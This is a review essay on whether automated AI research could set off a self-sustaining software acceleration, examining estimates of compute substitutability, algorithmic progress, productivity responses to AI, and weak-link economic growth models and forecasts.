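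*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the first attempt to estimate σ. It uses data on researchers' pay, staff numbers and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the labs used much more compute per researcher. Taken at face value, the data give a σ of 2.58, which would mean that researchers and compute replace each other easily.

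Each unit of compute became cheaper, but models grew so much that an experiment close to the size of the best models became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more experiments.

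The data contain only 27 observations, one per lab per year. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The second estimate is therefore hard to interpret, because it controls for training compute and also uses it to calculate research compute. The assumption may also be wrong. Cunningham and his co-authors cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, so experiments would have used about nine times as much. A constant error would matter little, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

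The first estimate is not robust either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold that determines whether there is a ceiling.

Better software lets a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, and it may also reduce the compute each experiment needs, which would favour the software loop. If both research inputs double whenever software becomes twice as good, compute never becomes the scarcer one, and r above 1 is enough for acceleration even if σ is zero. Whitfill and Wu point out that this might not help if an experiment has to be nearly as large as the best training run. Better software would then make the training run more powerful in the same proportion, and the lab could still run only the same number of experiments. Much of the dispute over σ is therefore about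 how small a useful experiment can be.

### Gains that appear only in larger training runs

Compute may also matter because an improvement that saves a lot of it in a very large training run may save little in a small one. Epoch AI estimated that training a language model to a given standard became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that gain by training small models and changing one component at a time.

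Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, but all the changes combined improved efficiency only 7.9 times. Even allowing for untested improvements, such as better training data, the total was below 100 times.

The missing gains appear to come from scale. Gundlach and his co-authors compared Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, with the earlier LSTMs. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated the Transformer's advantage at 352 times. A later change in how developers balance model size against the amount of training text gave a further 3.7-fold gain. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, counted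 in doublings.

On this account, the r that matters for a software-only acceleration could be lower than the usual estimates, which cover a period when the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year. If compute had stayed at the level of a small experiment, software might have become only about 20 times as efficient over that period, a smaller gain than chips made. Labs may also need large runs to discover improvements, since an idea that looks mediocre in a small test may be excellent at scale.

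Measuring progress also becomes ambiguous, because the result depends on the baseline. If one fixed improvement makes each of a series of ever larger Transformers twice as efficient, their advantage over an ordinary Transformer of the same size stays constant, but their advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year. Dividing that 63% by the growth of research input would give a high r even though nobody discovered anything during that period.

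The largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. Gundlach and his co-authors also warn that better settings for the LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. Cunningham and his co-authors still regard the evidence that past progress favoured large scale as conclusive, but they offer another explanation for it. Labs were expanding their compute, so they had every reason to look for ideas that work well at large scale. A lab with a fixed amount of compute would look for ideas that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Past data can't show how many such ideas exist, because hardly anyone with a large budget has searched for them.

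### Cunningham and co-authors' condition

All these estimates describe a world in which AI does all the research. To find out whether today's partial automation is already enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, Cunningham and his co-authors multiply three numbers:

r × (rise in research effort per point of AI capability) × (points gained from better software) > 1

The points are from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses results on many benchmarks to place AI models on a single scale. The condition concerns the effect of one improvement in a loop where better software makes AI models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and the extra effort improves software again.

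For r they use 1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year, while staff at the leading labs have grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips more than threefold. For the last term they use 6.5, from the historical relation between training compute and the index, on the assumption that twice-as-efficient software is worth as much as twice the compute. Each doubling of efficiency then adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, the condition becomes

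rise in research effort per point > 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

No study measures how much each additional point in a model's score raises engineers' productivity, so Cunningham and his co-authors estimate it roughly. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent Claude Code, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and his co-authors conclude that self-sustaining acceleration is not yet under way, because it would require 15% per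 point.

They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Research also depends on more than engineers' time, so research effort rises by less than engineers' productivity. Both points make the true response lower than 9%. But 9% is an average over 16 points. If the whole gain had come from the last eight, the recent response would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

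The threshold depends on r, and published estimates of software progress differ widely. The table keeps the other assumptions and is based on a hypothetical tripling of research input every year.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 0.68 | 23% |
| Epoch AI, training of language models | 3 times | 1 | 15% |
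| A 2025 estimate for all stages of development | 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| A 2026 estimate for all stages of development | 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, a response of 9% would already be enough. But research input may have grown much more than threefold over the period that estimate covers, which would make r lower. The conclusion that we are below the threshold is therefore tentative.

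The loop can speed up progress considerably even below the threshold. A response of 9% gives a loop gain of about 0.56, so software progress would eventually settle at about 2.3 times its rate without the loop.

There are several reasons to think the response is rising. Cunningham et al. note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also show that the response should rise with the share of research spending that goes on running AI models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Based on 2023 figures, one more point on the index is equivalent to having roughly 15% to 30% more AI researchers. At 30%, the condition would hold once about half of all research spending went on running AI models. At 15%, it would not quite hold even if all research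 spending did.

A test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also suggests that AI agents run out of easy improvements. The agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found the first speedups cheaply, but beyond a few thousand dollars per attempt, extra spending produced almost no further improvement. Human contributors kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed.

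Even if progress starts to accelerate, the acceleration could stop early. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process infinitely efficient would only double the efficiency of the whole run. Cunningham and his co-authors call the result a growth spurt. They also think software progress could accelerate on tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, before AI becomes much better at most other work.

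### The faster progress of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any specialised training. On a test made up of the company's own code, loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since fallen below 0.8. The models began solving open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. The plot of these losses shows the decline accelerating steeply in 2026.

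Comparing 2026 with earlier years somewhat exaggerates its progress, because the period before it was unusually slow. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's progress came mostly from later stages of training and from models that reason step by step. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that there is little test data.

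Even if the curve is exactly right, we can't infer the strength of the loop from it. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, which are inputs it chose to increase. It attributes a smaller part to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the company's most recent models.

A METR study of Anthropic gives more direct evidence. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the difference. It also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. That finding matters most here, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

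A doubling is close to what a loop gain of 0.56 would eventually produce, but the early stage of a self-sustaining acceleration would look the same. The two cases differ only later, when growth either settles at its new rate or keeps rising.

AI is contributing more to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark found that engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark also compared the research decisions of Claude models with those of human researchers. Models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Merging more code doesn't necessarily mean doing more research, and Cunningham and colleagues find the size of workers' reported productivity gains hard to interpret, though they consider the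 upward trend clear.

### Why faster progress does not reveal φ

Suppose a lab quadruples its research input within a few months and λ is 0.5. The growth rate of its software doubles, whatever the value of φ, because the existing stock of ideas has barely changed. If software had been tripling every year, it now improves ninefold a year. The value of φ becomes apparent only afterwards, and only if the lab then holds its input constant. With φ at 1, software would keep improving ninefold a year. With φ at 0.5, the pace would fall to slightly less than threefold a year within a year. With φ at 1.2, growth would speed up further.

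The labs have not stopped adding inputs, so nobody has seen this second stage. Long periods of steady growth are no better for measuring φ, because research input and technology rise together. Erdil and colleagues show that American research and TFP have moved so closely together since 1948 that 66 years of data provide about as much information for estimating λ and φ separately as three independent observations would. If research input is measured correctly, such data can be used to estimate r, but not to predict how progress would respond if one input grew and the others did not.

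### Measurements that would settle the question

Labs already have much of the missing information. Cunningham and his co-authors ask them to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI models, and how many technical advances AI produced. Researchers could then calculate the growth of total research input by averaging the growth of each input, weighted by its share of spending. There are currently no public figures for the compute used to run AI researchers. Estimates of efficiency at several sizes of training run would show how strongly progress depends on scale.

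A more revealing test would hold inputs fixed. Software improves so fast that a year would be long enough to tell very different values of φ apart. If software is tripling every year when a team's inputs freeze, the idea production function predicts:

| φ | Yearly improvement after one year of frozen inputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | 1.7 times |
| −1 | 1.4 times |

The freeze has two versions. To measure φ, the team would have to keep the same people, chips and AI model throughout. To find out whether the software loop sustains itself, it would keep the people and chips fixed but let its AI researchers upgrade to each better model they produced. No leading lab would freeze its main research programme while its rivals expanded, but a lab could freeze a single team working on a well-defined problem.

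Randomised experiments could settle the dispute over compute. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue that the existing data and assumptions are shakier than most people realise and that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to estimate σ. A lab could randomly assign teams to receive more researchers, more compute, or both. If a team with twice as much of everything makes twice the progress, λ is 1. Comparing that team with one that received only extra researchers shows how well researchers make up for scarce compute.

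The changes would have to be large. In the table on σ above, doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by 1.3 times if σ is 0.5 and by 1.5 times if it is 2.58, and noise could easily hide that difference in a study of a few dozen projects. With ten times as many researchers, the speedups are 1.8 and 4.6 times. Hiring ten times as many people for an experiment would be extremely expensive, but adding AI researchers is much cheaper, and the question is about AI researchers in particular.

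The cheapest option Cunningham and colleagues suggest is a survey in which managers at the labs estimate how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but almost nobody outside the labs currently has better estimates.

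## Do tasks that resist automation hold growth back?

Even if those experiments showed that AI software can improve itself faster and faster, the economy might speed up only a little. This could happen if the tasks behind most goods and services are weak links, so that the slowest to improve limits total output. This objection applies whichever growth model is right, and it seems to divide experts more than the speed of AI progress does. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

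### What unlimited software would be worth

The elasticity of substitution, σ, which described how well extra researchers make up for scarce compute, also describes how well one task substitutes for another. When σ is below 1 and a task becomes cheaper, buyers use more of it but spend a smaller share of their money on it.

Take an economy with two groups of tasks, X and Z, and let k = (1 − σ)/σ, which is positive when σ is below 1. Output Y is then given by

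1/Y^k = a/X^k + b/Z^k

where a and b are constants. In a competitive economy, the first term's share of the right-hand side equals X's share of total costs, s. If machines produce unlimited amounts of X, the first term vanishes and the right-hand side shrinks to 1 − s times its old value. Solving for Y, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

A trip shows why the gain is limited. If you spend a third of your travel time on a train and the rest walking, even an infinitely fast train would raise your average speed by only half. This matches the formula with σ = 0.5.

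Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply it to software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP, and to all cognitive work. They assume that half of the income that goes to labour, or a third of GDP, pays for work that people could do remotely on a computer. The table shows output as a multiple of its old level:

| Tasks with unlimited output | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
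|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (s = 1/3) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Everything except 5% of costs | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At their preferred value of σ, 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by only 19% (18% in their March 2026 draft). At σ = 1 the gain would be infinite, and the low explosion thresholds in the model by Davidson and his co-authors depend on that value.

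The 19% figure assumes that the output of all other tasks stays fixed, so the displaced half of the workforce in effect does nothing. If these people moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same kind of equation gives a gain of 48%. Once the economy had also doubled its stock of machines and buildings, output would be 2.4 times its old level. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar point about single jobs in May, according to Fortune (2026). He said that if AI does 90% of a job, the other 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. For this to happen across a whole industry, customers would also have to want ten times as much of what it produces.

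Weak links make gains smaller and losses larger. With σ at 0.3, unlimited software would raise output by 0.9%, but losing half of all software would lower it by 3.3%, and losing 90% would cut it roughly in half. Jones therefore warns that weak links could bring forward the risks of AI while delaying the benefits. For example, someone who used a powerful AI system to hack the financial system could do a great deal of damage by breaking one link.

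### Is σ really that low?

The gain from automating cognitive work ranges from 19% to 238% in the table, depending on σ. Jones and Tonetti base their value of σ on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. The average elasticity in a meta-analysis of these studies is 0.3, and more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. These figures should overstate σ, because they also include the effect of firms automating new tasks when wages rise, while σ describes only substitution among tasks.

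Their other evidence is the share of income that goes to computer owners. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late-1990s dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, although chips now have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If σ were above 1, falling computer prices should have raised the share, unless something else pushed it down.

This is reasonable evidence that σ has been below 1. It's weaker evidence for a value of 0.3, and it comes from price changes far smaller than those unlimited output would cause. People might replace scarce tasks more easily over several decades than in the years just after a price change, as they redesign products and buildings around what machines do well.

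### How much past growth came from automation

In Jones and Tonetti's framework, either people or machines do each task, and a firm automates a task once a machine can do it as cheaply as a person. The switch itself therefore adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because productivity on that task then grows as fast as machines improve.

The automation estimates come from ChatGPT, which listed the essential tasks in each industry and estimated how automated each one was in different years. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

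Automation also lets people concentrate on fewer tasks. If σ were 0, taking over 1.7% of the tasks that people still do could raise output by about 1.7%. With a higher σ, the plentiful automated tasks partly make up for the scarce human ones, and the gain is

growth from automation = yearly share of remaining human tasks automated ÷ (1 − σ)

or 2.4% a year in this case. The productivity of labour, adjusted for labour's changing share of income, grew by about 2.3% a year. That leaves nothing to explain by people getting better at unchanged tasks. Machines, by contrast, improved at their tasks by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than people did. If automation had stopped in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth.

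The result fits everyday experience. Without a computer, a graduate today is probably not much better at inverting a matrix than a graduate in 1950 was. But the numbers depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgements. If machines really took over tasks half as fast, the 3.6 points would fall to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti also assume that the tasks machines take over next use at least as much labour as the average remaining task.

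The estimates have changed from draft to draft, so it would be unwise to rely on any one figure. The February abstract, which the blog Marginal Revolution (2026) reprinted, put the gap between machines and people at 5 points or more, and the March draft put it at 3 or more across industries. In *Past Automation and Future*, a summary of a February seminar, Balsinde reports that automation explained around half of past growth, well below the 87% in the March draft. Jones and Tonetti published another version through the National Bureau of Economic Research in November.

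### What the simulations predict

The chapter by Aghion and colleagues had already shown that hard-to-substitute tasks slow growth, but that growth can still explode in their model if AI takes over every task in both production and research. In that model, however, machines don't get better at their tasks, and the pace of automation is set from outside. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. The simulations set λ at 1 and φ at −2.

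Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation assumes that machines keep improving as they have in private business as a whole. Growth in income per person rises from 2% to about 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be at constant growth. They ran it with machines eventually doing every task, with people keeping 3% of tasks forever, and with people's share shrinking towards zero but never reaching it. The three versions are almost identical for 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines take over every task. If people keep 3%, growth ends up at 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve.

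In the faster simulation, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have. Growth starts at 4.2%, about twice the rate America has had, and approaches 10% by 2040. It becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Even in this simulation, growth explodes only after machines have taken over the last weak links, which takes decades. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper whose analysis mostly dates from June, found that AI's effect on overall productivity growth was still small.

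### Forecasts for the next 15 years

Charles Jones argues in his *Journal of Economic Perspectives* article, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, that growth is held back by "weak links", the tasks that are hardest to automate. An economist today has about 100 million times as much computing power as one in the 1970s but isn't 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide which hypothesis to test. Jones describes one future in which growth accelerates sharply within 25 to 30 years and another in which AI resembles electricity or the internet, and he expects something in between. Growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links.

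Jones now works for Anthropic. According to the author's note in Jones (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of the article, Anthropic approached him when the article was already in proof, and he is on leave as a paid employee there from 30 June 2026. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, also reports the move. The article forecasts slower growth than Amodei does, who has said AI could push growth to about 10% to 15% a year.

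In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas consider double-digit growth extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and suggest a baseline of 4% to 5%. They recommend thinking about income levels before growth rates. If Americans become twice as rich in 15 years, which sounds like a lot, growth averages 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, they would be ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

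Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep exploding, so their doubts are about the economy. They argue that double-digit growth requires five things:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of shifting their money to scarce materials or to work where they want a human being.
- Firms invest enough to produce the extra output, and somebody buys it.
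- Cyberattacks using AI don't destroy much of the gain.
- Automated research makes technology grow explosively.

The second condition is the weak-link argument stated in terms of spending. Only the last condition depends on φ, and it may not be necessary. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that an economy that could build its own workers might grow by 30% a year without any technical progress. Moll and Imas have bet that American growth in income per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They could easily win the bet and still be wrong about double-digit growth, which could stay below 15% or come after 2033.

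Anthropic published economic scenarios in 2026. According to Moll and Imas, growth reaches double digits only in the "extreme" scenario and stays in single digits in the "modest" and "substantial" ones, although Anthropic's chief executive has presented double-digit growth as a real possibility.

GDP may also understate what people gain. Coey (2025), a critic of weak-link forecasts, points out that AI could transform large parts of the economy and greatly raise living standards even while total growth stays slow. Similarly, Timothy Taylor suggests in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), on the Conversable Economist blog, that if AI-based research gave people several more decades of healthy life, that might matter more to them than faster growth.

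### Critics who expect the last tasks to go quickly

The formula for growth from automation shows what the optimists need. With σ at 0.3, and assuming that investment in machines keeps up:

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Growth from automation |
|---|---|
| 1.7%, as in American private business since 1950 | 2.4% |
| 3.2% | 4.5%, in the middle of Moll and Imas's baseline |
| 4.2%, as in the computer industry from 1987 to 2017 | 6% |
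| 7% | 10% |

Double-digit growth would require machines to take over human tasks about four times as fast as they have since 1950. At that rate, machines would do half of the tasks people still do today in ten years. If σ were 0.5, the required rate would be 5%.

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor expects even faster growth, of at least 30% a year by 2040. He thinks σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links, so what matters is how soon robots can do general work as well as people, which he expects around 2030. He adds that the data in Jones and Tonetti's paper end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have had much effect. He also reports that a draft later than March's sets σ at 0.2 and has a fastest case, "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which growth reaches 13% by 2040.

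The point about the data is a good one. Jones himself reports that by mid-2026 AI could complete software projects that take a person 12 hours, with a 50% success rate, up from 11 minutes two years earlier. If AI improved that fast across the economy, the past 70 years would be a poor guide. But AI has advanced fastest in software. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing other tasks, such as rewiring a renovated building or looking after a confused patient at night, for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor gives reasons to expect capable robots, but much less evidence that firms could build them cheaply, in large numbers, within a few years.

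Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises Jones and Tonetti's model. In their simulations, a new idea improves machines at every task by the same percentage. But firms would have strong reasons to aim research at the tasks that hold them back, because improving those would be the most profitable. If the construction industry were waiting for electricians, for example, a robot that could wire a house would be very profitable. Coey also suggests modelling AI systems as workers whose numbers grow through investment, which would weaken the main limit on growth in the model.

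These changes would speed up the simulations, but nobody has yet shown by how much. Coey concedes that it's much easier to suggest extensions than to build the models. Past firms also had a profit motive to automate their bottlenecks, and the historical 1.7% a year already reflects their efforts. The argument for faster automation therefore depends on AI being better than earlier machines at the remaining tasks.

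### Weak links inside research

The gain from unlimited software doesn't depend on φ. With a higher φ, software improves sooner and the economy reaches the same ceiling sooner. But research also consists of tasks, and in research φ determines what happens after the ceiling is reached. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses shares of research costs to argue that bottlenecks could limit AI's effect on growth even when AI automates research.

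Suppose AI does an unlimited amount of the work that makes up half of research costs, such as reading papers and writing code, while experiments remain as slow as before. If σ is 0.3, research input rises by 35%. If λ is 1 and technology was growing by 2% a year, growth rises to 2.7%. As after any one-off rise in research effort, growth stays at the higher rate if φ is 1 and gradually falls back if φ is −2. With φ at −2, technology ends up about 10% better than it would have been. If φ is below 1, AI would have to keep taking over more research tasks to keep growth higher than it would otherwise be.

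### Two explanations for the same history

Weak links and falling research productivity are also rival explanations for why computers didn't speed up growth. Jones thinks each technology runs out of ideas, so inventions such as electricity and the internet may have kept growth at 2% when it would otherwise have slowed. Weak links could produce a similar pattern even if ideas were no harder to find. When computers' share of income was 4.3%, a 10% improvement in all computers raised output by about 0.43%. Now that their share is 3%, the same improvement raises output by 0.3%. Economists who measure progress by TFP would record this smaller gain as falling research productivity.

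So the economy-wide estimate of φ, roughly −2, probably includes some of the effect of weak links. Jones and Tonetti use that estimate and then add weak links, which looks like counting the same problem twice. Their method mostly avoids this, as the loop gain in their model shows:

loop gain = r × (θ_L + θ_K × c/(1 − c))

Here c is capital's long-run share of income, about 0.36. A 1% rise in the stock of ideas makes machines θ_K percent better at their tasks and people θ_L percent better at theirs. In the slower simulation, r is one third, θ_K is 4.1 and θ_L is 0.5, so the loop gain is about 0.95. With 1% population growth, long-run growth would be 19% a year, but the economy would take centuries to reach that rate. In the faster simulation, θ_K is about 10 and the loop gain is 2.06, well above the threshold of 1.

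Jones and Tonetti chose θ_K to match how fast machines have improved. If they had set φ at 0, so that r was 1, the stock of ideas would have grown three times as fast. Each 1% increase in ideas would then have accounted for only a third as much improvement in machines, and the loop gain would have been the same. For φ below 1, choosing its value in this model is mostly a choice of unit for counting ideas. This is no longer true at φ = 1, because the growth of research spending would already have made technology accelerate.

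The value of φ matters much more if AI changes it. Coey thinks AI might raise φ by making it easier to find and combine earlier discoveries, and raise λ by directing research better. If φ rose from −2 to −1 and nothing else changed, the loop gain in the slower simulation would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. Weak links would still delay the explosion, which takes roughly 40 years even in the faster simulation, where the loop gain is about 2.
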